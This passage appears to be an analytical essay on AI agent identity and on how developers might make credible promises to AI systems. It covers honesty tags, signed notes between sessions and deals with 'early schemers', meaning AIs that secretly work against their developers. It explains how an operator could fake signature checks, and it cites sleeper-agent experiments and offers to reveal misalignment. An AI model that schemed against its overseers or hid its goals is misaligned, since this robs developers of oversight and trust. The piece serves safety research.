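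David Lewis defended identity differently in 1976, arguing that there were two people all along, who shared a single body and mind until the operation. On this view, each survivor is identical to one of the people who existed before, so identity and psychological continuity always coincide. If the same were true of the agent, two agents would have made Monday's promise with one signature. The supplier would then have two debtors, although nobody could have known this on Monday.

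The key doesn't show which of these views is right. Any number of agents can hold the key used to sign Monday's promise, but at most one of them can be the agent that signed it. If holding the key were enough to be Monday's agent, A and B would both be that agent, and so the same agent as each other. Yet by Friday A may have signed a contract that B has no record of. Holding that key isn't necessary either, because an agent can replace its key and remain the same agent. Requiring matching memory or weights as well doesn't help, because the operator can copy those too.

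A rule can single out one successor only if it refers to something that at most one agent can have, such as the next entry in a single ledger, a particular chip, or a public statement by the operator naming one successor. The agent's founding statement could include a rule that whichever copy records the next ledger entry remains the agent, and that the other must take a new key and name.

Not every commitment needs such a rule. Both copies can truthfully claim the forecaster's history, and readers can credit the forecast to that history without choosing between them, as long as they don't count it as two successes. For the debt, it would be enough to say that either copy may pay and that one payment settles it. An exclusive licence or a single vote does need a rule that names one holder. If the founding statement contains no rule, the supplier's best course is to ask the operator for the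 $100.

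## What an AI can check about its own past and its developer's promises

The data supplier can look up Monday's promise in its own records, but the agent has only its notes, and no memory to compare them with if somebody has changed them. An AI has similar difficulty checking its developer's promises, because the developer controls its training and much of what it reads.

### A signed note from an earlier session

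Suppose that in session 12 the operator asked the forecasting agent to delete its wrong forecasts from its website. The agent refused, and left a signed note asking later sessions to refuse too. In session 40 the operator asks again, and the harness loads a different note: "Agreed in session 12 to delete the wrong forecasts." This note has a signature as well, so the agent checks it:

1. The harness loads the note, the signature and the agent's public key from storage.
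2. The model asks a tool to check the signature.
3. The tool runs, and the harness adds the result, "valid", to the context.

The model sees only text throughout, so the operator can make the false note pass in several ways:

- Change the stored key. The operator generates a new key pair, signs the false note with it, and puts the new public key in place of the agent's. The tool works correctly and reports a valid signature.
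- Change the tool. The operator installs a program that always prints "valid", like the rigged software that Wright could have used in his demonstrations.
- Change the report. The tool finds that the signature is invalid, but the harness writes "valid" into the context.

Any one of these is enough. An operator who can use the agent's private key can sign the false note with it, and so doesn't need any of them.

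The operator can also leave notes out. Even if the agent keeps them in a linked log, a session that receives notes 1 to 11 can't tell that there was a twelfth.

The agent might try to avoid the tool by doing the arithmetic itself. Checking one Ed25519 signature takes roughly 3,500 multiplications of 77-digit numbers. Long multiplication would require about 20 million products of single digits, and one mistake would make the answer wrong. Even a model that never made mistakes would have to write its working into the context, where the operator could edit it.

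Signed notes are more useful against people who have less access than the operator. *Proposal for cryptographic method to rigorously verify LLM* addresses the risk that a user or application could edit earlier turns of a conversation. The model might then believe it had said something it never said, and reveal information it should withhold. The paper proposes a wrapper around the model that signs every turn, so that a user who edits the text can't produce a matching signature. *VCT* (2026), a system for hashing and signing transcripts of conversations with language models, assumes that each public key belongs to the party named as its owner. The agent in session 40 can't establish this for its own key.

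### Anchors the operator can't change

An operator who rents a model from another company can't change its weights, so the operator can't quietly replace a public key that the model learned in training from thousands of web pages. The model is unlikely to have learned the agent's own key, since training usually finished before the agent existed. But it might have learned the key of a public log or a well-known organisation, which could confirm that the agent's key is genuine. The model would have to reproduce all 64 characters of that learned key correctly, or it would reject genuine signatures.

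If an AI learns a public key in training, the operator can't trick it by supplying a false key during a session. But the AI still needs a tool to check signatures, and the operator can fake the tool's result.

If session 12 recorded a hash of its note in a public log, an outsider who has the note can check that it existed by the date of the entry. But session 40 reads the log through the harness, so the operator can show it a false copy.

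If a model could check signatures reliably by itself, these two anchors would work much better together. The model could generate a random challenge and send it to the log, which would sign it together with the log's latest root. The operator would carry the messages and could refuse to deliver them, but it couldn't forge the reply. It could also rerun the session with the random numbers from an earlier run, so that the model generated the same challenge and the operator could reuse the old reply.

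Someone else could also check signatures before the model sees the text. Tretyakov's *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* describes an enforcement point that intercepts each incoming text, checks its signature against a list of trusted public keys, and applies access rules before the text enters the context. If the company hosting the model ran this system, the agent's operator couldn't fake the result, but the agent would depend on the hosting company and on whoever chose the trusted keys.

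| What session 40 relies on | What this prevents | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A key in the agent's storage | Forgery by someone who can edit only the notes | Change the key, the tool or the report |
| A key the model learned in training | Replacement of that key | Change the tool or the report |
| A public log, read through the harness | Secret changes to the log itself | Show the session a false copy |
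| A check by the hosting company | A false result from the operator's tool | Withhold the note |

In every row, an operator with access to the agent's private key can also sign new false notes but can't backdate them in the log.

The hosting company also needs a way to tell the model that a text has passed the check, such as a marker that the operator can't insert. Researchers have proposed such a marker for promises that developers make to their own AIs.

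### Reserved tags for honest statements

A developer might offer to pay a model for revealing that its goals differ from the ones the developer intended. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers routinely test models in invented situations. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that a company choose an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters, and commit to being honest with a model whenever the company puts that string in the model's context. The commitment wouldn't apply to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

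Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this idea into a set of rules that an AI company could adopt. Forethought, a research organisation, published the draft in May as a "rough research note" and isn't sure that its approach is the best one. The company would reserve a pair of tags and promise not to deceive a model intentionally with any statement between them. Among the main rules are these:

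- Only designated administrators may use the tags, and they should use them rarely.
- The company filters the tags, and strings that resemble them, out of text from users and internal tools.
- Training teaches the model to recognise the real tags and to distinguish them from copies with different spacing or capital letters. The company could also give the tag its own token, which a filter could then block.
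- The company logs every authorised use and every unauthorised use it knows of. A compliance officer reviews the log each quarter and publishes a report.

The promise has two exceptions. Pre-training data may contain false statements between the tags, because people will discuss the tags online and get some things wrong. The company may also test a model with false statements between the tags if the model has to withstand any possible input and the company can't filter the tags out. It must first train that model not to trust the tags.

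Finnveden accepts a similar exception. He thinks a company will have to choose, for each model, whether it can test the model on every plausible kind of input or communicate with it credibly. But the model learns which option the company chose from its training and prompts, and the company controls both.

A missing tag isn't meant to suggest a lie. Under the draft, the company can keep running experiments with invented situations and create versions of a model that think another company made them. It can't make deceptive offers of cooperation to a version that doesn't know about the policy, except when testing a model that has to withstand any input.

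### Comparing a tag with a signature

A tag is more like a bearer token than a signature, because anyone who can insert the tag into the context can put any statement inside it.

| | Reserved tag | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery by outsiders | Depends on the company's filter | Infeasible without the private key |
| Link to a particular text | None | Each signature fits only one text |
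| Checking by the model without tools | Possible, though a similar string may confuse it | Not practical |
| Lying by the developer | Possible | Possible |
| Proof to others that the developer made the statement | None from the transcript alone | Yes, for anyone who knows the developer's public key |

One reader of the forum version of *Being honest with AIs* objected that a single defector could ruin the scheme, and that millions of people would want to misuse the string. Finnveden replied that companies should filter it out for this reason. A filter works only where the company controls what reaches the model, so it doesn't help once somebody has downloaded or stolen the weights. Forethought recognises that a company may be unable to filter much of a model's use, and wants the company to train the model to understand how weak the enforcement is.

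Users could also try to convince a model that some other string is the real one. Finnveden suggests training models to be sceptical and to trust only the string they learned in training.

A signature doesn't need a filter, but an outsider could replay a signed promise to another instance unless the signed text identifies the recipient and includes a date or challenge.

The tag's main advantage is that a model can recognise it just by reading. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could check in its own forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token. The model would need a tool to do the check, and he guesses that guaranteeing that nobody has tampered with the tool is about as hard as guaranteeing a filter. The tag may be better for an agent whose operator rents the model, because the operator controls the agent's tools but not the hosting company's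 filter.

Forethought also considers keeping the string secret and publishing its hash. The public would then have evidence that the company had committed to one string, and outsiders wouldn't know what to type. But a model that saw the string would need a tool to hash it and compare the result with the published hash, and the company could fake the tool's output.

Neither tags nor signatures stop the developer from lying. The company can place a false offer between its tags or sign one with its own key, and the model can't detect the lie from either. A transcript containing the tags doesn't prove that the company made the offer, because anyone can type them into a text file. If the company signed the offer, though, anyone with a copy can prove it to a court or a journalist. A company could therefore use the tags to address the model and put a salted hash of the signed offer in a public log.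 Somebody outside the company would need to keep the signed offer and the salt.

### Reasons to believe a developer

A model therefore has to judge whether the company is likely to keep its word. Forethought's draft encourages employees to report violations and requires the company to leave examples of violations in its pre-training data. It also suggests that a company could sign a contract agreeing to pay penalties if it breaks the policy. A commenter on the forum version of *Being honest with AIs* argued that such penalties are essential, because people don't lend a million dollars on good faith, even to friends they consider honest.

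Finnveden hopes that if a company makes a promise publicly and people discuss it widely, future models will read those discussions in training and judge that the company couldn't have faked them all. A company could also let a model browse the internet for evidence of the promise. To fake the evidence, the company would have to keep pausing the model and inventing pages to match its searches, which Finnveden thinks might be harder than preparing false documents in advance. But language models can write such pages quickly, so the difference may be small.

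In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests relying on named individuals who promise to honour a deal. A reader objected in the comments that an AI can hardly verify that the contract exists or that the lab isn't faking the AI's surroundings. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem with no clever solution. He thinks promises are more credible to an AI that can move freely around the internet than to one that receives only filtered text, because the lab would have more to fake. Another reader pointed out that this freedom also makes the AI harder to monitor.

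Future models may read about past experiments, and the record is mixed. Finnveden criticises an experiment in the *Sleeper Agents* paper because researchers made the model an offer similar to a real deal and did not follow through, even when it confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main commitments. The prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models, but Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the situation when Claude asked for more information.

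Another commenter doubted that any of this could be real cooperation. A developer chooses an AI's training data and can restart its training from scratch, and so has more influence over it than parents have over a child. The commenter argued that an AI can't consent to terms set by someone with that much control, and proposed neutral arbiters with technical skills who had committed not to develop AI.

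### Claiming a reward years later

An AI may find it hard to claim what it was promised, even if the company intends to keep its word. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers deals with AIs that secretly work against their developers but aren't yet powerful enough to take control. Since an AI can't enforce a contract, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The foundation would probably hold most of the money for years, until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side.

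By default, the AI will have forgotten the negotiation by then. Stastny and colleagues point out that negotiating is therefore riskier for the AI than for the humans, who may keep any information it revealed. The AI also has to keep the deal in other sessions where it knows nothing about it. Stastny and colleagues suggest adding the AI's own summary of the deal to later prompts, or training the model on documents about the deal, which they think is probably the best option. A summary has the same weaknesses as any other note from an earlier session. A memory created by training is safer from operators who can't change the weights, but the developer could train a model to remember a deal that never took place.

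Suppose an instance accepts an offer in 2026, and the trustees decide in 2036 that it kept its word. They then have to find the AI that earned the money.

To use a key, the harness would generate a key pair during the negotiation, and the foundation would write the public key into the deal. In 2036 the trustees would send a challenge and work with whoever signed it. But the instance ended in 2026, so someone else would have had to keep the private key. Nobody could sign if the key was lost, and if the company had kept it, the company could sign as the AI and tell the trustees how to spend the money.

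Forethought's draft describes an alternative that doesn't require the AI to prove anything. The company would keep the weights of every model it deployed, unless a model asked it not to. It would also keep the prompts and context from tests and other situations in which it deceived a model. The company could then compensate the model, or make a deal with it, in the state the model was in when it made its decision.

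To use such records, the trustees could load the weights and give the model the recorded text. The same weights and text produce the same internal state, apart from small rounding differences. The trustees could then ask the model what it wanted done with the money.

This works only if the record is complete and genuine. A missing system prompt would put the restored model in a different state, and a company that wanted to pay less could edit the terms. To guard against this, the parties could publish a salted hash of the weights, the context and the terms on the day of the deal, and give the foundation a copy of all three. For a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, that copy would be about two terabytes.

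The draft explicitly requires the company to keep the context when it deceives a model, but not when it makes an honest offer. The company would log the use of the tags, but the log may not include the whole conversation. Stastny and colleagues suggest that the foundation may have to ensure that the weights and important conversations survive. In a footnote, Forethought adds that the company should ideally be able to delete stored weights quickly if an AI takeover were imminent, so the evidence might not last.

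Saved weights could also help settle a dispute over whether a model wrote a particular reply. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it might write next. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the fact that the logarithms of these probabilities lie on a high-dimensional ellipse determined by the model's parameters. For large models, someone who doesn't know the ellipse can't practically produce logarithms that fit it. If somebody recorded the logarithms for a reply in 2026, a judge with the saved weights could later check whether they fit the model's ellipse.

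Unlike verifying a digital signature, this check requires the secret itself, so anyone who can run it may also be able to forge a match. It would therefore give the trustees little protection against a developer that invented a conversation. Every instance of a model also has the same ellipse, so no one can tell from the numbers which instance wrote the reply.

### Finding one instance among many

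Suppose the company sent the same offer to 1,000 instances of one model, and 600 accepted in exactly the same words while 400 refused.

| Evidence kept | What it picks out |
|---|---|
| Weights | All 1,000 instances |
| Weights and recorded context | The 600 that accepted, as a group |
| A separate key for each instance | One instance, if nobody copied its key |

Of these, only a separate key could distinguish one accepting instance from another. It would let the trustees link a message to a particular run in 2026, but it couldn't restore that run. The saved files could restore an AI in the right state, but the trustees couldn't choose which of the 600 instances to restore, because all 600 transcripts lead to the same state. The trustees could restore that state as often as they liked, and each copy would have an equal claim, as after any other split.

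Those who proposed these deals are unsure whom a company should pay. Forethought lists as candidates a model's weights, an instance with a particular prompt, and a larger system made of many instances, and adds that the concept of an individual may not apply to AI at all. Finnveden doubts that an AI with one prompt would be happy to let another AI represent it just because they share weights. Stastny and colleagues worry that an AI might be "fragmented in some sense", scheming in some contexts but not in others, so that the part that made a deal couldn't bind the rest. When a reader asked whether today's systems were anything like agents with the same identity and intentions over several years, Nardo agreed that they weren't.

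Finnveden suggests a way to compensate models that avoids some of these questions. If people can't reconstruct what happened, they could run the saved models in many realistic situations, observe how often the models choose to help, and compensate them for their average willingness. The reward would then go to the model as a whole, including the instances that refused.

The trustees could also give the money to a cause, one of the uses Stastny and colleagues mention. They would then need to know only what the AI wanted. If the 600 restored copies all named the same charity, it wouldn't matter which of them had earned the donation. But the deal would still have to specify whether the company owed one payment or 600.
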